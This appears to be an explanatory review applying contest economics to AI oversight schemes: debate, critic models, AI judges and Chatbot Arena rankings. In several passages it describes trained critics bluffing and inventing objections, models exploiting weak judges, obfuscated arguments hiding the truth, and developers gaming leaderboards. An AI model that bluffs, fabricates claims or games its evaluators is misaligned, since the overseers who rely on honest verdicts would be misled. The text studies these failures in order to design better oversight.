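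The buyer must remember the information it buys while deciding what else to buy. Suppose it must choose between raw beans, boiled beans and rice. One seller offers the fact that raw beans are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. While the buyer is deciding between these offers, a third seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxin. If the buyer used this third fact only to decide which of the others to buy and then forgot it, it would choose rice and miss the best option. In the recursive protocol, the buyer can use everything it has bought in later decisions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a rational buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can't expect to do better under any other protocol that bars the buyer from using information it hasn't bought. They have built a working server but report no measurements of how well real models use it.

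They also adapt the idea to training, where one model can supply all the information. Copies of the model contribute in turn until no copy has an expected gain from adding anything. A person who has read everything then estimates how much each contribution improved the decision. Each copy's reward is that estimate minus the cost of producing its contribution. In equilibrium, only the first copy contributes, and no later copy could profitably add to what it provides.

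This can keep the truth from coming out. Suppose an argument for the right answer costs little to make, a misleading reply also costs little, and answering that reply costs 100, far more than the decision is worth. The first copy predicts that the reply will come and that nobody will pay to answer it, so it doesn't give the right answer. Obfuscated arguments cause the same problem in debate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present this problem as a flaw in their mechanism, and hope to prove that the loss can't exceed the cost of defending the correct information.

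### Rival advisers with different biases

An adviser may care more about what the user does than about being believed. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the economics of competition in persuasion to conversations between a user and several such advisers, all with the same information. No adviser needs to share the user's aims, but some weighted average of the advisers' aims must come close to them.

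They give the example of a doctor who consults three AI systems, each sponsored by a different company with one drug. Each system values the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the three is therefore the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Because the extra 0.1 is the same for every drug, it doesn't affect which drug is best, so the average matches the doctor's aims exactly, although no single system does.

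Let ε be the largest gap, over all actions and states of the world, that remains between the weighted average of the advisers' aims and the user's aims after adding or subtracting a constant. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. Any adviser could switch to behaving as an aligned adviser would, and the user would then do at least as well as with an aligned adviser. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so the present outcome serves each adviser's aims at least as well as the outcome after switching would. The present outcome therefore also scores at least as well on the weighted average of their aims. Since that average is within ε of the user's aims, the user can be at most 2ε worse off.

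The result of the switch has to be the same whichever adviser makes it. This condition holds if an adviser can tell the user enough to identify the best action, or if the user first evaluates all the advisers and then deals only with the best one.

Advisers with opposite biases may not reveal everything if they ignore one another. In another of the paper's examples, a defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and a judge hears a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor says nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer makes half the guilty cases look innocent. The judge gets a value of 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. In equilibrium, each would have to allow for what the other might reveal.

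A bias that all the advisers share doesn't average out. Suppose instead that all three systems overvalue prescribing any drug by 0.3 relative to recommending exercise. Every weighted average then has the same bias. Adding the best constant still leaves drugs overvalued by 0.15 and exercise undervalued by 0.15, so ε is 0.15, which permits a loss of 0.3. If exercise would help a patient by 0.2 more than any drug, all three systems still prefer that the doctor prescribe a drug, so none gains by mentioning exercise, and neither would a fourth adviser with the same bias.

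Collina and colleagues also calculate how many advisers are enough when each one's errors are independent and average zero. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, their formula gives 415 advisers for a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. Far fewer might be enough if their advice is weighted well, but developers who train on similar data and copy each other's methods are unlikely to make independent errors.

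Their experiments give the condition some support. In one, a language model rated films under 100 differently worded prompts, and the results were compared with average human ratings. The best weighted combination had about 75% less squared error than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so the choice of weights matters, although the user never has to know them. On moral judgements, the best combination cut the error by about half, but the "human" was the same model with another prompt, so this test could not detect the model's own biases. In simulated games with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second adviser clearly improved the user's result.

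The theory assumes that the user correctly works out what each adviser's words imply, which rules out judge hacking. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised for this reason and because real companies may never reach the equilibrium.

### Leaderboards as contests for rank

Public leaderboards rank models by people's preferences. Anyone can enter a prompt on Chatbot Arena, the best known, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard estimates each model's strength from these votes, assuming that a model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). This is the raffle form of the contest formula, with strength in place of effort. On the conventional scale, a model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

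Developers care about their rank because press coverage and customers go to the models at the top. One developer can rise only if another falls, so part of their effort to climb is bound to cancel out. The leaderboard's users gain if the contest leads to better models or a more accurate ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The paper found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, Google had ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

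Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because each score is partly luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the highest score among 27 identical copies would average about 20 points above the model's true strength. If every developer submitted 27 copies and kept the best score, all the scores would rise together, and the ranking would need 27 times as many votes to become only slightly more reliable. If only some developers do it, a weaker model can overtake a stronger one.

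Private testing can also find a version that voters really prefer. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena, the current name of the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that helping developers identify their best models is good. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that optimising for "millions of people's preferences" is positive. Whether they are right depends on how well votes reflect quality.

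A model's leaderboard score may not apply to the version that people can use. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters, which differed from the one people could download. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results.

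Developers also learn what voters like from the prompts they receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, with no human votes. The results resemble judge hacking, but they don't measure how much any company gained on the real leaderboard.

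The two sides disagree most about how large an advantage private testing gives. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle this, because their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the fuller account gives about 50 points from 20. Arena notes that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the researchers assume the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. Much of the gap between 11 points and the 20 calculated above comes from the number of votes, because more votes reduce the effect of luck on each score, so picking the highest score gains less.

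Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every private score and cap the number of versions, suggesting three at a time.

Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, adopts neither proposal. Developers may still test several versions in private, and Arena gives them the results and removes the models. But if a developer later releases one of these models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it isn't. Arena also keeps a public list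 of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, while only 47 were officially listed as retired.

New votes correct for luck because they play no part in choosing which version to release, but they can't correct for a version that won by appealing to voters' weaknesses, since the new voters probably share them. A developer that can run many private tests also keeps its advantage in learning what those weaknesses are.

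## Rules that change what competitors spend effort on

Arena still lets developers test many versions in private, but it requires fresh votes after release, which makes a lucky score less valuable. Debate designers can also use rules to change which kinds of effort help competitors win. Economists have mostly studied how much effort each rule produces. An overseer also needs to know whether the effort informs the judge, and the evidence from AI systems on that question is less complete.

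### Limits and prices

In the contest model, an equal cap on effort saves resources, but it helps the truth only when lying is easier than honesty. A designer can also penalize effort. Kenton and colleagues did both with their critics. Requiring brevity did little harm on their math problems, where peak accuracy was similar under all three word limits.

Restricting the format of the proposer's solutions hurt accuracy. In runs without a critic, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics.

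Making effort more expensive doesn't always reduce waste. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* studies people who take costly actions to prove their ability, such as sitting exams to impress employers. Suppose it is worth q to be thought to have ability q, and an exam of difficulty a costs a/q, so able people find it easier. In equilibrium, a person of ability q sits an exam of difficulty q²/2. This costs q/2, or half of what the recognition is worth. If every exam becomes twice as costly, people sit exams half as difficult and still lose q/2. The paper's general formula for the share wasted is

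β/(β + σ),

where β is the percentage rise in the value of recognition when ability rises by 1%, and σ is the percentage fall in the cost of a given exam. Neither the difficulty of the exams nor the size of the stakes appears in it. In one version with a single prize and N candidates, the share is (N − 1)/N, exactly as in the raffle contest. But the employer in the signalling model learns everyone's ability, while a raffle between equal competitors reveals nothing, so the same rate of waste can buy very different amounts of information.

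In the raffle, doubling the price of effort for both sides halves their effort and leaves their spending unchanged. For AI debaters, however, a length penalty only deducts points from their score. If a higher penalty halves the number of words they write, the operator uses less computing power and the judge has less to read.

The formula also suggests that σ is a better target than price. With β at 1, raising σ from 1 to 3 cuts the waste from 50% to 25%, because able people can then set themselves apart with less effort. By analogy, a debate designer could look for rules that make a true objection easier to support than a false one, such as requiring the critic to supply an input on which the program fails.

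### Softer verdicts and handicaps

*Extractive Contest Design* (Kawamori, 2020) considers an organiser who wants contestants to spend as much as possible. If all contestants value the prize equally, together they spend its full value at a decisiveness of 2, however many enter. In equilibrium, only two compete, and each spends half the prize's value. An overseer who pays for the effort will usually want a less decisive contest.

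A contest's decisiveness depends on how the judge's votes are converted into a reward. Suppose each of eight independent votes has a 60% chance of going to the truthful side. If the reward is the share of votes, that side earns 0.60 on average. If the majority winner takes everything and ties count as half, it earns about 0.71. In a close contest, majority rule roughly doubles the effect of any advantage, whether it comes from truth or from effort. A contest with a decisiveness of 1 under vote shares would therefore have a decisiveness slightly above 2 under majority rule, and at that level two equal competitors no longer settle on a steady level of effort. An overseer can reward debaters by vote share, as Kenton and colleagues do, and still act on the majority verdict from the same eight votes.

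A designer who doesn't know which side is wrong can still handicap a role, such as the critic's. Suppose the truth advantage is 3 and 80% of the proposer's answers are right. If the judge holds the critic to a higher standard that doubles the odds in the proposer's favour, then at equal effort the judge accepts 86% of right answers instead of 75%, and rejects 60% of wrong ones instead of 75%. Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, though it would fall to 73% if only half the answers were right. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrinks from 50 points to 46, so the proposer gets a slightly weaker training signal even when the verdicts improve.

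Elasky and colleagues tried something similar by telling the judge to demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, to lean towards acceptance when in doubt, to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example. For the smaller of two Qwen judges, removing all four instructions raised macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774 under consultancy and barely changed it under debate. In some debates, the judge following the original instructions had invented a counterexample and rejected a program that both proposer and critic had correctly said worked. Telling a weak judge to be rigorous evidently doesn't make it rigorous, though the experiment can't show which of the four instructions lowered its score.

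### Who moves first and who speaks last

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) examines contests in which later competitors can see how much effort earlier ones have made. With a prize of 100 and a decisiveness of 1, two equal competitors spend 25 each, whether they choose at the same time or in turn. With three, choosing in turn raises the total from 66.7 (22.2 each) to 78.9 (35.9, 26.3 and 16.7, in order), which is more than four competitors would spend choosing at the same time.

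When competitors choose their effort in turn and can see earlier choices, the early movers put in more effort to discourage the later ones, who cut back by less than the early movers add. Even the first mover's profit is lower than if everyone had chosen at once, 9.6 instead of 11.1. The effect grows quickly with the number of competitors, and five choosing in sequence put in more total effort than 24 choosing at once. An organiser who wants to limit effort should therefore hide each competitor's effort from the others.

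Hinnosaar notes that order matters even for two competitors if they are unequal. The weighted contest formula gives these results when truth has an advantage of 3:

| Prize of 100, decisiveness of 1 | Truth wins | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides choose together | 75% | 37.5 |
| Wrong side commits first | 83% | 22.2 |
| Right side commits first | 100% | 33.3 |

In the last row, the side that is right puts in just enough effort that its opponent would be worse off making any, so the opponent gives up. Showing effort in sequence therefore increases waste among three equal competitors, but it reduces waste and improves verdicts when two unequal sides compete.

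These results depend on the second mover saving something by giving up. An AI debater saves nothing unless the designer has penalised effort. Without that penalty, the main benefit of going second is seeing what the other side has said before answering, and trained critics have exploited the last word in this way. Simultaneous final statements remove that advantage. Elasky and colleagues use simultaneous speeches in every round, so neither side sees the other's speech until both have finished. The drawback is that neither side can reply to a new claim in the other's closing speech. A designer could ban new evidence at that stage, but the judge would have to recognise which evidence was new.

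### How many rounds to allow

Suppose two equal competitors play the best of three rounds for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total spending in that round. They spend 16.4 each on the opening round. The winner then has three times as much at stake in the second round as the loser, so the leader spends 14.1, the other spends 4.7, and the leader wins 75% of the time. If a deciding round is needed, each spends 25. Their combined spending averages 64, compared with 50 for a single round. Although the opening round is evenly matched, its winner takes the prize 87.5% of the time.

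Economists call it the *discouragement effect* when a competitor who falls behind reduces their effort. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* traces the effect to rules that count wins regardless of their order, so that an early lucky win never loses its value. Requiring consecutive wins weakens the effect, as does randomly resetting a tug-of-war to its starting point, because any lead can then be lost.

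Discouraging the side that falls behind saves effort, but that side may stop producing evidence even when it is right and was only unlucky at the start. Judges create this kind of early lead when they announce a winner after each round, but not when they give a single verdict at the end. A judge that forgets earlier rounds keeps both sides working, but the last speech then alone decides the outcome.

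The AI evidence on rounds comes from adding speeches to a debate rather than holding separate contests. A rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge in training and changed few verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' tests. Adding a rebuttal also cuts the share of debates that train the solution from half to a third under Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, because it learns from one randomly chosen turn of each debate. They also had to reduce the learning rate to a quarter of the single-player setting to keep training with two roles stable.

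### When the evaluator works harder

A designer can improve the judge instead of changing the competitors' rules. This also changes what the competitors do, sometimes in unwelcome ways. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models a journal whose authors use AI to polish their papers and whose reviewers can use it to write reports on papers they haven't read.

Polishing makes a paper more impressive without improving the research. The journal accepts a fixed share of submissions, 30% in the main numerical example. All authors face the same incentives and polish equally, so each has a 30% chance of acceptance, the same as if nobody had polished. Economists call a contest with this kind of cancelling effort a rat race.

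A reviewer who reads the paper reports its quality, plus β times its polish, plus random error. (This β is not the one in the signalling formula.) A reviewer who doesn't read it submits pure noise. If m is the share of reviewers who read, polish affects the average report in proportion to βm. Polishing therefore raises the average report more when more reviewers read the paper, and authors are better off when fewer do.

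Reviewers in the model earn credit for appearing to have done the work. While AI reports look poor, reluctant reviewers decline the invitation. Once an AI report earns about a third of the credit of a real one, they accept and have the AI write the report. In the example, the share of reviewers who read the paper drops at that point from 100% to 12.5%. The journal gets more willing reviewers but much less information from them.

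Before the drop, the journal should accept fewer papers. The papers it accepts are then better, and authors spend so much less effort on polishing that they gain too. After the drop, Hakobyan finds that the journal should screen out AI-written reports and accept more papers. Screening raises the share of real reviews, which makes polishing worthwhile again, and the higher acceptance rate compensates authors for the renewed competition to polish. This reversal assumes that the journal must not leave authors worse off. Inviting more reviewers wouldn't compensate them. As the number per paper rises from 1 to 20, polishing roughly quadruples and an author's expected payoff falls from 0.29 to 0.19, where a publication is worth 1.

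The direction of the effect depends on what "working harder" means. Hakobyan's conscientious reviewers read more, but polish impresses them just as much. A reviewer who could tell polish from substance would have a lower β. In the model, halving β halves the polishing and cuts the resources it uses to a quarter. Giving an AI judge more time to read could therefore increase the reward for style, while giving it a way to run the code should reduce it.

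Kenton and colleagues found that their critics bluffed more when the judge was weaker. This is compatible with the previous finding, although the patterns look opposite. A shirking reviewer's report is noise that nothing in the paper can influence, so persuasion is pointless. The weakened AI judge was still influenced by the critic's arguments but could no longer check them. A designer who upgrades a judge should therefore re-examine how the competitors behave, since their earlier behaviour was a response to the old judge.

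### Agreeing, bluffing and being useful

Carro and colleagues required each debater to defend its assigned statement for three rounds without conceding. This guaranteed the judge an argument for both sides, but one debater had to keep defending a false statement. Elasky and colleagues let critics agree with the answer they were reviewing. When these critics made mistakes, they usually accepted a wrong answer rather than inventing a fault in a right one.

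Those critics hadn't trained for a reward, and training on a constant-sum reward teaches critics not to agree. A designer could prevent this by rewarding agreement. Suppose 80% of solutions are right, and an objection wins 12.5% of the votes against a right solution and 75% against a wrong one. If a critic earns 0.3 for agreeing and otherwise earns its share of the votes, agreeing with right solutions and attacking wrong ones earns 0.39 on average. Always agreeing earns 0.30 and always attacking earns 0.25, so the honest strategy earns the most. But if the critic learns to win 40% of the votes against right solutions, always attacking earns 0.47, and the reward for agreeing no longer favors honesty. Letting critics agree seems safest when they haven't trained against the judge, since allowing draws brought no benefit in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs.

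Penalties for false claims discourage bluffing directly. In the contest model, larger penalties for lying make the truth more likely to win and reduce total effort. The penalty has to be large if lies are rarely detected. If a vote is worth 1, an invented objection that wins one vote in eight gains 0.125 on average, so a checker that catches 10% of invented objections deters them only if the penalty exceeds 1.25. If the checker also wrongly flags 2% of true claims, an honest critic loses at least 0.025 per true claim on average and may say less.

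Kenton and colleagues set no penalty for false claims, so a critic that invented a quotation lost reward only if the judge noticed. A simple program could check each quotation against the solution being criticised using very little computation, and software can also run a claimed counterexample to test it. Misleading emphasis and selective evidence are much harder to penalise, because someone has to decide what a fair account would have included.

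The most direct rule rewards a critic for making the judge's verdict more accurate. If the judge's confidence in a solution falls from 60% to 30% after a critique, the rule rewards the critic if the solution is wrong and penalizes it if the solution is right, which discourages attacks on right solutions. Applying the rule requires knowing the correct answer, and the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained on a similar reward improved only slowly. Such a critic has to learn to raise the judge's confidence in right solutions as well as lower it in wrong ones, which Kenton and colleagues think is harder than learning only to attack.

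If only a tenth of the questions have known answers, the designer could multiply the reward by ten on those and give none on the rest. The average incentive would be the same as long as the critic couldn't tell which questions carried a reward, but the reward would be much noisier. Noise matters because a rule can be sound in theory and still fail in training, as Guan and Hou found with prover-estimator debate.

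### Whether an extra round pays for itself

These figures are invented for illustration. An overseer needs 1,000 verdicts, and each additional correct one is worth $40. An extra round raises accuracy from 78% to 80%, which gives 20 more correct verdicts, worth $800. The round costs $0.50 per verdict, or $500 in total, so the overseer gains $300. If the overseer instead uses a critic that adds $3 per verdict without improving accuracy, the overseer loses $3,000, even if the critiques are impressive.

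The break-even price is the gain in accuracy multiplied by the value of a correct verdict. If a correct verdict is worth $40, a gain of two percentage points justifies spending up to $0.80 per verdict. The $3 critic would have to raise accuracy by 7.5 points to break even. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the overseer should count and price the two errors separately.

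Such a small gain is hard to measure. If the extra round corrects 40 verdicts and spoils 20 in a trial of 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The benefit per 1,000 verdicts could then be from $200 to $1,400. Because that range includes the $500 cost, the trial isn't enough to determine whether the round is worth buying.

### How to run the joint-effort test

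1. Collect questions with reliable answers that resemble the real work. Fix the proposed answers in advance, with plenty of both right and wrong ones, so that only the arguments vary.
2. Record the judge's verdict on each answer before it sees any argument.
3. Choose a measure of effort that can rise equally on both sides, such as the number of drafts or the length of private reasoning. For trained debaters, use successive versions from the training run and confirm that the later ones are more skilful. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* does this by having the versions debate one another.
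4. Run four combinations on the same questions: both sides low, both high, and each side high alone. Add a higher level if the budget allows, because the effect can reverse.
5. Spend the same extra computing power without an opponent, as a control.
6. Save every raw reply, and count separately those that the software couldn't read.
7. Compare the verdicts question by question, and decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the cost.

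The main result is how much accuracy changes when both sides go from low to high effort. If it doesn't change, the runs in which only one side increases its effort help explain why. If extra effort by either side alone shifts verdicts but extra effort by both does not, the efforts cancel. If extra effort by one side doesn't shift verdicts either, the judge is probably ignoring the additional material.

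Elasky and colleagues ran a control that other studies could copy. Instead of a critic, they gave the judge a second consultant, who solved the problem and defended an answer independently. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points with the larger Qwen pairing, a gain that could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one. Adding a second advocate therefore did not substitute for adding a critic.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows why raw replies should be saved. In it, pairs of AI judges debated which of two responses was better. When a very small model debated a strong one, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points between the opening round and the final verdict. But the software had counted any unreadable opening verdict as a vote for response A, and nobody had saved the replies. Suppose 40% of a judge's opening replies were unreadable, A was the better response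 half the time, and the judge was right in 85% of its readable replies. Its opening score would be 71%. If every later reply were readable, its score would rise to 85% even if the debate had not changed any of its judgments.

To compare formats, Elasky and colleagues resample their questions 10,000 times and recalculate the difference each time. Even with their large programming sample, they could have missed a gain of a few points, and a smaller study that finds no difference may easily have missed an effect large enough to matter.

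When the correct answers aren't known, the overseer can count how many verdicts change when both sides work harder, because accuracy can't change by more than that share. If 97% of verdicts stay the same, the extra effort changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, and an expensive round is hard to justify. But the count doesn't show whether the changed verdicts are more accurate or less, so it can't distinguish informative effort from misleading effort. Greater confidence or closer agreement among judges doesn't show this either, since Zhou's three judges came to agree on more wrong answers as training went on.

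A good result on checkable questions may also fail to carry over to other questions. When a question has a known answer, somebody was usually able to find the errors, so checkable questions under-represent the obfuscated arguments that make hard questions dangerous. Competitors also change as they train. Repeating the test during training can catch a judge that is starting to fail on checkable questions, but a steady score doesn't rule out failure on the rest.
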